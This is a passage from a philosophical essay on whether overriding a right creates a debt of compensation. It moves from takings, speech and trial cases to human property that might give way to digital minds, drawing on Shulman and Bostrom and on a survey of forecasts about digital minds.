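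Such losses are common and usually easy to measure. *Public Benefit Private Burden* (Warren, Tiezzi and Menjou 2026) found more than 2,700 claims for damage by law enforcement in 222 American jurisdictions between 2015 and 2023. The median claim was for $1,260, and over 90 per cent of the claimants were not the people the police were after. Local governments denied 60 per cent of the claims whose outcome was known. The study comes from the Institute for Justice, which campaigns for property owners.

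It is more natural to think that Pena had a right to intact walls and that the courts have treated him badly than to conclude from this that he had no such right. But someone who says this is judging the law by a moral view about compensation, and so can't cite the law as independent support for that view.

Even when the state pays compensation, an overridden right may not be the reason. In *Armstrong v. United States* (1960), the Supreme Court said that the compensation requirement exists to stop the government from "forcing some people alone to bear public burdens" that everyone ought to share. Thomson's argument for sharing the cost of a rescue is very similar, and it doesn't require an infringed right. Burden-sharing also explains why people don't expect compensation for taxes. The state takes a taxpayer's money for a public purpose, just as it took the farmer's field, but a fair tax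 already spreads the burden, and paying everyone back would defeat its purpose. A theory that relies only on the persistence of property rights has trouble explaining this difference. But burden-sharing doesn't explain how Pena and the speaker were treated, since each of them alone bears the burden of something that benefits the public.

### Should the law pay more?

Schauer offers two ways to resolve the anomaly but doesn't choose between them. One is to accept that the law is at fault and should do more for people whose rights it justifiably overrides. He doesn't insist on cash, which can be insulting, as in his example of someone who has to miss a friend's party and sends apologies and ten dollars. A city that stops a speech could instead offer the speaker a hall and police protection the following week, which would cost little and restore most of what she lost.

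This is harder to apply to the closed trial. A second, public trial would expose the undercover officers, and it seems odd to pay a defendant who would have been convicted in any case. Brink, a generalist about rights of this kind, thinks that only some permissible infringements leave a remainder. Even then, what is owed may not be money. Hunters who enter an empty cabin to telephone for an ambulance owe its owner an explanation and an apology, but they owe compensation only if they damaged something. If remainders vary like this, generalists need not regard every uncompensated loss as an anomaly. But they then need to say which overridden rights leave a remainder, and the absence of one is little evidence about whether there was a right.

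### A right to a better justification

The alternative is to redefine what a right-holder has a right to. A criminal defendant has no right to go free, only a right that the state not convict him without proof beyond reasonable doubt. Schauer suggests that a right to free speech might similarly be a right that nobody restrict one's speech without a *heightened justification*, meaning a stronger reason than restricting other conduct requires. American courts already apply strict scrutiny to laws that classify people by race, for example, while most other laws need only a rational basis. If the police stop a speaker because there really is a clear and present danger of violence, she has received everything she had a right to. According to Schauer, she has therefore lost nothing, and nobody owes her redress.

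This would explain much of the law, but it is surprisingly close to the view he rejected. No justified restriction ever infringes a right to a heightened justification, so such rights are absolute. They differ from Oberdiek's right not to be killed unjustly only in that their standard is somewhat more definite. His complaint about guidance applies here too, since a police officer who wants to know whether stopping the speech would infringe the speaker's right must first find out whether the danger is great enough.

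The fact that a person's right was satisfied also doesn't show that nobody owes her anything. That inference assumes the infringement thesis, that only infringements create such debts. Schauer mentions a nurse whom New Jersey quarantined for eighty hours after she had been exposed to a contagious disease. If the state had an excellent reason, she may have received everything that her right to liberty promised. But she was still confined for other people's safety, and it seems reasonable for those people to make up her lost wages. A specificationist who thinks that the hiker should pay for the window can hardly disagree.

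The comparison with criminal trials raises the same difficulty. Suppose a jury convicts an innocent man on evidence that met the standard he was entitled to, proof beyond reasonable doubt. As Ferreres Comella points out, when we discover such a mistake, we often believe the man deserves some kind of compensation. Either his right was broader than a right to a high standard of proof, or the state can owe him compensation without having infringed a right.

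Schauer admits that his account fits land badly, since the farmer gets paid however good the reason for the road. He suspects this is due to the text of the Fifth Amendment, or to a long-standing feeling that land is more real than other things people have rights to. A 1987 Supreme Court opinion he quotes may offer a neater answer. It said that the amendment does not prohibit taking property but "places a condition on the exercise of that power". On that reading, the farmer has a right that the state not take his field without paying, and this right includes the kind of compensation clause specificationists describe. Takings would then be poor evidence of a remainder. But this doesn't explain why the drafters gave such a clause to landowners and not to speakers.

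Barclay (2025), in *Constitutional Rights as Protected Reasons*, proposes a different account, on which a constitutional right gives officials a reason to protect some interest and forbids them to act on certain reasons against protecting it. Officials may still restrict the right if a permitted aim truly conflicts with it. Unlike a right to a heightened justification, a right of this kind is still overridden when the state restricts it for a good reason, so the puzzle about redress returns. In her main example, a government wants to widen a highway for safety, and the work would destroy an Indigenous sacred site. A farmer whose field the new lane crossed would get the market price, but worshippers who didn't own the site would have no property for the state to pay for.

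It is also possible that much constitutional law isn't about what the state owes particular people. *Constitutional Private Law* (2025) distinguishes the part that determines whether official acts are valid from the part that, like private law, redresses wrongs to individuals. If the hostile-audience rule determines only what the police have the power to do, a court that upholds their decision has not considered whether they owe the speaker anything. Her lack of a remedy would then not be evidence about whether a moral right of hers survived.

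The difference between land and speech may also reflect two ways of protecting people. The state can take a field for almost any public purpose as long as it pays, but it can't silence a speaker just by paying her. It must instead meet a demanding test. This arrangement is sensible and probably better for most speakers, but the few whose speech the state has good enough reason to stop get no compensation.

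The size of a debt is therefore a poor guide to the importance of the right behind it. A landowner who loses a strip of lawn to a road gets its market value, while a defendant whose right to a public trial is overridden gets nothing. When the law requires payment for a rightful act, the person has usually lost property with a price, but Pena's shop shows that the law does not always require payment even then. If overriding a right were sufficient to create a debt, and more important rights created larger debts, we would expect the speaker and the defendant to be among those owed the most.

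## Human entitlements that yield to digital minds

The farmer, the speaker and the shopkeeper all gave way to the interests of other humans. People may one day also have to give way to *digital minds*, which run on computers and have interests of their own. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that such minds could have much stronger claims than humans to scarce resources. They call a being a *super-beneficiary* if it is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being.

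A digital mind might be a super-beneficiary because it needs few resources to stay alive, thinks thousands of times faster than a human, or feels more intense pleasures than a human brain can. Shulman and Bostrom think that if the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, this would be a powerful argument for giving scarce energy to the digital minds.

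A simple utilitarian would have to give super-beneficiaries everything and let humanity die out once it was no longer useful. Someone who believes in rights can reply that a government may not redistribute people's possessions just because others would benefit more from them. But people also depend on shares of a common fund, such as a universal basic income. If digital minds multiply quickly and are entitled to the same payment as humans, that payment will eventually fall below what a human needs to live.

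Neither theory of rights has to say that a right is overridden when each human's equal share shrinks because digital minds also receive one, since the right was only ever to an equal share. A human also loses nothing she had if a government gives digital minds something that nobody owns. Most resources in space, for example, are still unclaimed, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) urges early work on the legal framework for property claims there. Specificationists and generalists disagree only when a government takes something that a particular human already holds.

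### What forecasters expect

For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people with expertise in digital minds, AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields in February and March 2025. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, with a capacity for welfare at least roughly as great as a human's. The median respondent thought there was a 90 per cent chance that such minds are possible in principle. The median estimate of the probability that someone will have created one was 20 per cent by 2030, 40 per cent by 2040, 50 per cent by 2050 and 65 per cent by 2100.

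Respondents to the survey also estimated how quickly digital minds would multiply if the first was a machine-learning system created by 2040. The median respondent expected their combined capacity for welfare to match that of 1,000 humans after one year, a million after two years, a billion after five and a trillion after ten. Some expected much slower growth, and the mean time to reach a billion was 89 years, even excluding answers of "never".

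Respondents were more doubtful about super-beneficiaries, which the survey defined as digital minds with over 1,000 times a typical human's capacity for welfare. When asked what share of digital minds' welfare would come from such beings ten years after the first digital mind, they most often answered zero. The median was 7.5 per cent and the mean 23.1 per cent. Some thought building them would take breakthroughs unlikely to come so soon, or that developers would prefer many cheaper systems. Others doubted that welfare grows in proportion to computing power, or that "1,000 times a human's welfare" means anything.

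These doubts should give human owners only limited reassurance, because the survey asked about capacity, whereas Shulman and Bostrom define super-beneficiaries by efficiency. A digital mind with an ordinary human capacity for welfare that runs on a hundredth of the energy is a super-beneficiary by their definition but not by the survey's. The respondents seem to have thought that a huge number of minds with roughly human capacities was more likely than a few with far greater ones. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the paper conflates these two possibilities. The difference matters for a theory of rights, since a large population has many claims of ordinary strength, while a single mind with far greater capacities has only its own.

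Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably has too many people who think digital minds are likely or important. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) raises the separate problem that digital minds might have strong desires but few conscious experiences. Philosophers disagree about whether desires alone would support strong claims about these minds' welfare.

### A resource worth 100

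The closest recent work on rights addresses the reverse question of whether AI systems' rights would have to yield to human safety. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) argue that even if some future AI systems were legal persons, American law would let the government suspend dangerous ones after a fair procedure. They note that one could say either that the suspension infringes the system's right or that the right never ruled out such a suspension, but they set the question aside as "primarily verbal".

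That is reasonable if the only question is whether the government may use the switch. But they also suggest that the government might have to spend something every year on finding ways to return suspended systems to society. A generalist can explain this spending as something owed because a right was overridden, whereas a specificationist would need another reason for it. Nobody seems to have applied the two theories to humans who give way to digital minds, so their implications for such cases have to be inferred from the theories themselves.

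Suppose a government takes a plot of land worth 100 from a human landowner and gives it to some digital minds, who will use it to generate power. Suppose also that this is permissible.

| Account | Does anyone owe her anything? | How much? | Who pays? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalism | Normally yes, because the government infringed her right | Up to 100 | The government |
| Specified right with a bare exception | No, because her right never covered this case | 0 | Nobody |
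| Specified right with a compensation clause | Yes, because she had a right to be paid | 100, if the clause requires full payment | The government |
| Holistic Specification (Zylberman) | Only if the digital minds' rights leave her a right to payment | Between 0 and 100 | Whoever her remaining right is against |
| Equal burden-sharing | Yes, because she should not bear the cost alone | 100*n*/(*n* + 1), shared with *n* others | The *n* others |

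A generalist who agrees with Thomson about sharing burdens might accept compensation of less than 100. The government could pay it from taxes or charge the digital minds, who now have the land.

On Zylberman's account, only the digital minds' rights can limit the landowner's right. Suppose they have a right to enough energy to keep existing, and that producing it requires 40 per cent of her land. The government may then take that 40 per cent, but taking more would violate her right. Whether it should pay her the full value of what it takes depends on whether the digital minds have a right to free energy or only a right to buy it. If they have no right to any of the land, the government may not take any of it, and if it already has, it should return the land instead of paying for it.

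Under equal sharing, the landowner and the *n* others each bear 100/(*n* + 1), and she gets back the rest. She receives 90 if there are nine others and 99.9 if there are 999.

The formula works less well if the government takes 100 from every human. In a country of 1,000 humans, if only humans share the burden, each bears 100 and gets no compensation. If 999,000 digital minds share it too, each of the million bears 0.1, so every human gets back 99.9, but the digital minds return nearly everything the government gave them. Equal sharing can therefore compensate the humans without undoing most of the transfer only if the digital minds have used the land to produce something extra.

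Equal payments may not be equal burdens. Suppose the landowner shares a loss of 100 units with one digital mind that loses ten times as much well-being as she does from each unit it gives up. If they split the loss equally, she receives 50 units in compensation. If they sacrifice equal amounts of well-being, the digital mind pays her only about 9 units and she bears the other 91. The digital mind's efficiency at turning resources into well-being, which was the reason for taking her land, then also reduces her compensation.

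### When the emergency never ends

A larger difference from the cabin case is that the reason for taking the landowner's land does not go away. After the blizzard, the hiker's need no longer competes with the cabin owner's interest in being paid. But if digital minds get twenty times as much well-being from 100 as the landowner does, they will also get twenty times as much from the 100 that the government could pay her.

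Anyone who thinks this outweighed the landowner's right to the land has to explain why it doesn't also outweigh her right to payment. A generalist might say the right to payment is more stringent, as Thomson thought when she discussed the locked box. But on Thomson's later view, stringency depends on how bad the infringement would be for the holder. The landowner loses 100 if she loses the land without payment, and the payment is also worth 100.

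The government could pay her with something digital minds have little use for, such as an empty house, or from the extra wealth they produce. Shulman and Bostrom consider giving super-beneficiaries 99.99 per cent of all resources and humans the other 0.01 per cent. They expect digital minds to create so much wealth that this could be over 90 per cent as good for humans as having everything. If total resources grew ten-thousandfold, 0.01 per cent of them would equal everything that exists now.

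They recommend this division partly because any single moral theory may be wrong, and partly because the division would reduce conflict. It would give the same share to a human who had never owned anything, so it isn't compensation for an overridden right. It could still leave the landowner better off than before. Generalists who require compensation only for a loss would then have to decide whether to compare her position with the one she had before the transfer or with the one she would have had if she had received the share and kept her land.

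### Whether copies count separately

The number of digital minds affects both the case for taking the land and the amount each party pays afterwards. Suppose the landowner splits her loss of 100 equally with 999 exact copies of one digital mind and no one else. She receives 99.9 if each copy counts separately, but only 50 if they count as one.

Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the same one. *Eigenism* (2026) proposes an ethics in which identical copies share the weight of a single pattern. It compares them to the last thousand copies of *Hamlet*, where destroying one loses nothing unique. Deleting a copy is a small loss only while the copies remain identical, so they would begin to count separately as their experiences diverged.

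*How to Count AIs* (2026), which is mainly about legal liability, instead counts coherent bundles of beliefs and desires, so several systems that behave as one agent could count as one. But the best way to count agents for a lawsuit may not be the best way to count beings who can suffer. If two identical copies are both in pain, it is natural to think there is twice as much pain as when only one is.

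Whichever counting method a government uses, it should use the same one to decide whether to take the land and to divide the cost of compensating the landowner. It shouldn't count 999 beneficiaries for the first purpose and one contributor for the second. However, consistency doesn't fully protect the landowner. A digital mind that copies itself a million times could make its claim to the land a million times stronger, but under equal sharing it would never have to pay her more than 100.

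Shulman and Bostrom discuss a similar problem with elections, where someone might win by making the most copies of herself. They suggest that people who copy themselves might have to share their existing voting power with the copies. A government could likewise make copies share one claim to other people's land. This seems fair when the original made the copies to strengthen its claim, but it is harsher on copies who have since led separate lives and had no say in how they came to exist.

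### Needs and gains

The transfer may not have been permissible in the first place. Digital minds might need the landowner's resources to survive, or they might only benefit a lot from having them. In her 1977 paper, Thomson limits her examples of permissible redistribution to cases of need. A child's need for a drug may justify taking it, but someone who wants a colour television may not take another person's money to buy one, even if the other person is rich and there is no other way to get it.

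Thomson also denies that producing more good is enough to justify an act. If Bert owns an aspirin and doesn't want Alfred to have it, giving it to Alfred might violate Bert's right even if it did more good. On this view, super-beneficiaries don't get a claim to the land just because they would be happier with it than its owner is. But she admits that she has no account of how needs differ from mere wants.

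Her redistribution cases concern human needs, but she thinks nonhuman interests can also override a human's right. She says we may pinch a person without his consent to save a cow from excruciating suffering. If a cow's agony can justify a pinch, a digital mind's agony could presumably justify switching off someone's television to free up electricity. This comparison alone would not justify taking a person's land.

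Some of the digital minds that Shulman and Bostrom describe would have needs. Competition could drive their wages down to the cost of running them, and companies might delete them whenever a better version came out. A mind about to be deleted because it can't pay for electricity seems to be in much the same position as the child who needs the drug.

A freezing hiker needs warmth immediately, but a digital mind could be suspended until a new power station is built. As Alexander and Simon explain, suspension could preserve the mind's complete state. They compare it to dreamless sleep and think it may be even less harmful, because people age while they sleep. Permanent suspension would amount to deletion, so the mind would still need power eventually, but that need would seldom require taking someone's land today.

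If a company deletes old minds to save money, a government could also require it to store them instead. This alternative matters because a need seems more likely to override an owner's right when it can't be met any other way. Thomson attributes this point to an imaginary version of Nozick and grants that it raises a hard question. But her argument about the eleven citizens implies that the landowner may have to pay part of the storage cost even if nobody may take her land.

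Faster thinking makes needs and gains harder to separate. With twice the hardware, a digital mind might experience two years in each calendar year. Shulman and Bostrom think subjective time is the right measure of how much someone gains from a longer life, so one could argue that the mind needs faster hardware for the same reason the child needs medicine. This argument isn't convincing if the mind can expect to run indefinitely, because without the hardware it would have the same experiences later, whereas the child would never have hers.

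Specificationists who follow Wellman have more trouble excluding gains, because a great increase in someone's well-being is surely among the reasons they must weigh. They could say that such gains never count against a person's control of her property, but that restriction does not follow from their theory of rights. Generalists need a similar restriction to explain why gains can't override a right, and Thomson's examples only suggest where the limit might be.

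### Claims that grow with the claimant

Zylberman's account avoids part of this difficulty because the digital minds would need a competing right. Alexander and Simon suggest that future AI persons would have a right to continue existing. This right might include access to energy, they say, much as humans have rights to food and water, though they don't necessarily endorse this addition. They also say that fundamental rights take precedence over property rights. Such a right could limit the landowner's right, but it would cover only the energy the minds need to exist, not whatever would make them ecstatic.

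A digital mind might have rights without feeling anything. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that an AI system without sentience could count as a person in John Rawls's political sense if it had a sense of justice and a conception of the good. Rights with this basis would presumably not become stronger as a mind's capacity for enjoyment increased.

So Zylberman's account protects the landowner well against one enormously happy mind, but less well against many minds, because each new digital mind might bring a new right to energy, and together these rights could severely limit hers. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who wanted to reproduce this quickly might first have to post a bond large enough to meet the offspring's needs. Whoever created the new claimants would then bear the cost.

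On Thomson's view of stringency, digital minds could have stronger rights than ours. Suppose the hiker takes shelter in an unstaffed data centre instead of a cabin. She can survive only by diverting power from a digital mind, and doing so will erase its memories of the past three days. If the mind runs a thousand times faster than a human, it will lose about eight years of memories. If stringency depends on how bad an infringement is for the holder, this mind has a much more stringent claim against the hiker than the cabin owner had over his chairs. Her need to survive might still override that claim, but this is no longer obvious.

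It doesn't follow that the mind may take things from her. The stringency of her claim to her own land depends on what she would lose, not on how much a digital mind would gain. The thesis makes digital minds' own property more secure. It threatens human property only if digital minds also have claims to what humans hold and the more stringent claim prevails.

Thomson's earlier version, which makes a right's stringency depend on how much its holder values a thing, would be harder to apply. Shulman and Bostrom explain that a standard utility function represents how strong a preference is only relative to the same person's other preferences. Multiplying every number in a digital mind's utility function by 1,000 wouldn't change its choices, so we can't tell from the numbers alone that it values a kilowatt-hour more than the landowner does. A developer might also build minds that care immensely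 about trivial things. Thomson made an exception for preferences that somebody immorally instilled, but it is unclear whether that would cover a preference that a mind had from the start.

### Rights that shrink unnoticed

Suppose the landowner's right has an exception for any being that would benefit at least fifty times as much from her land. At first nobody meets this condition. Twenty years later a few digital minds do, and after another twenty years billions do. Her right has not changed, and nobody has infringed it, but it no longer protects anything she owns. A specificationist who uses a bare exception has no reason to say anyone ever owed her anything.

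Generalists can describe this loss more naturally. If the government takes ten plots worth 100 each, it overrides her right ten times and may owe her as much as 1,000. The growing bill would show clearly how much humans were giving up. But generalism doesn't guarantee that anyone will pay, and a right that others' interests nearly always override isn't much better than one that no longer applies.

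A specified right can require the same compensation if it includes a clause for full payment. The government would then owe the landowner 1,000 for the ten plots, and it would violate her right if it refused to pay. The worry about rights shrinking unnoticed is therefore a good objection to exceptions without compensation, but not to specificationism in general. The clause is secure only if its justification doesn't depend on who would benefit most from the money. Otherwise, the digital minds' growing interests could justify removing the clause, just as they justified the exception.

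The clause might instead rest on the value of being able to make plans, which Oberdiek considered one reason for having property. That value remains when somebody more efficient arrives, though one could still ask how much it should count against an enormous gain in well-being.

It also gives digital minds a reason to accept the clause. Shulman and Bostrom think a fair arrangement should not treat beings differently merely because they run on different material, and they expect newer digital minds to make older ones obsolete. A super-beneficiary that took the landowner's plot without paying could later lose it, also without payment, to a newer digital mind.
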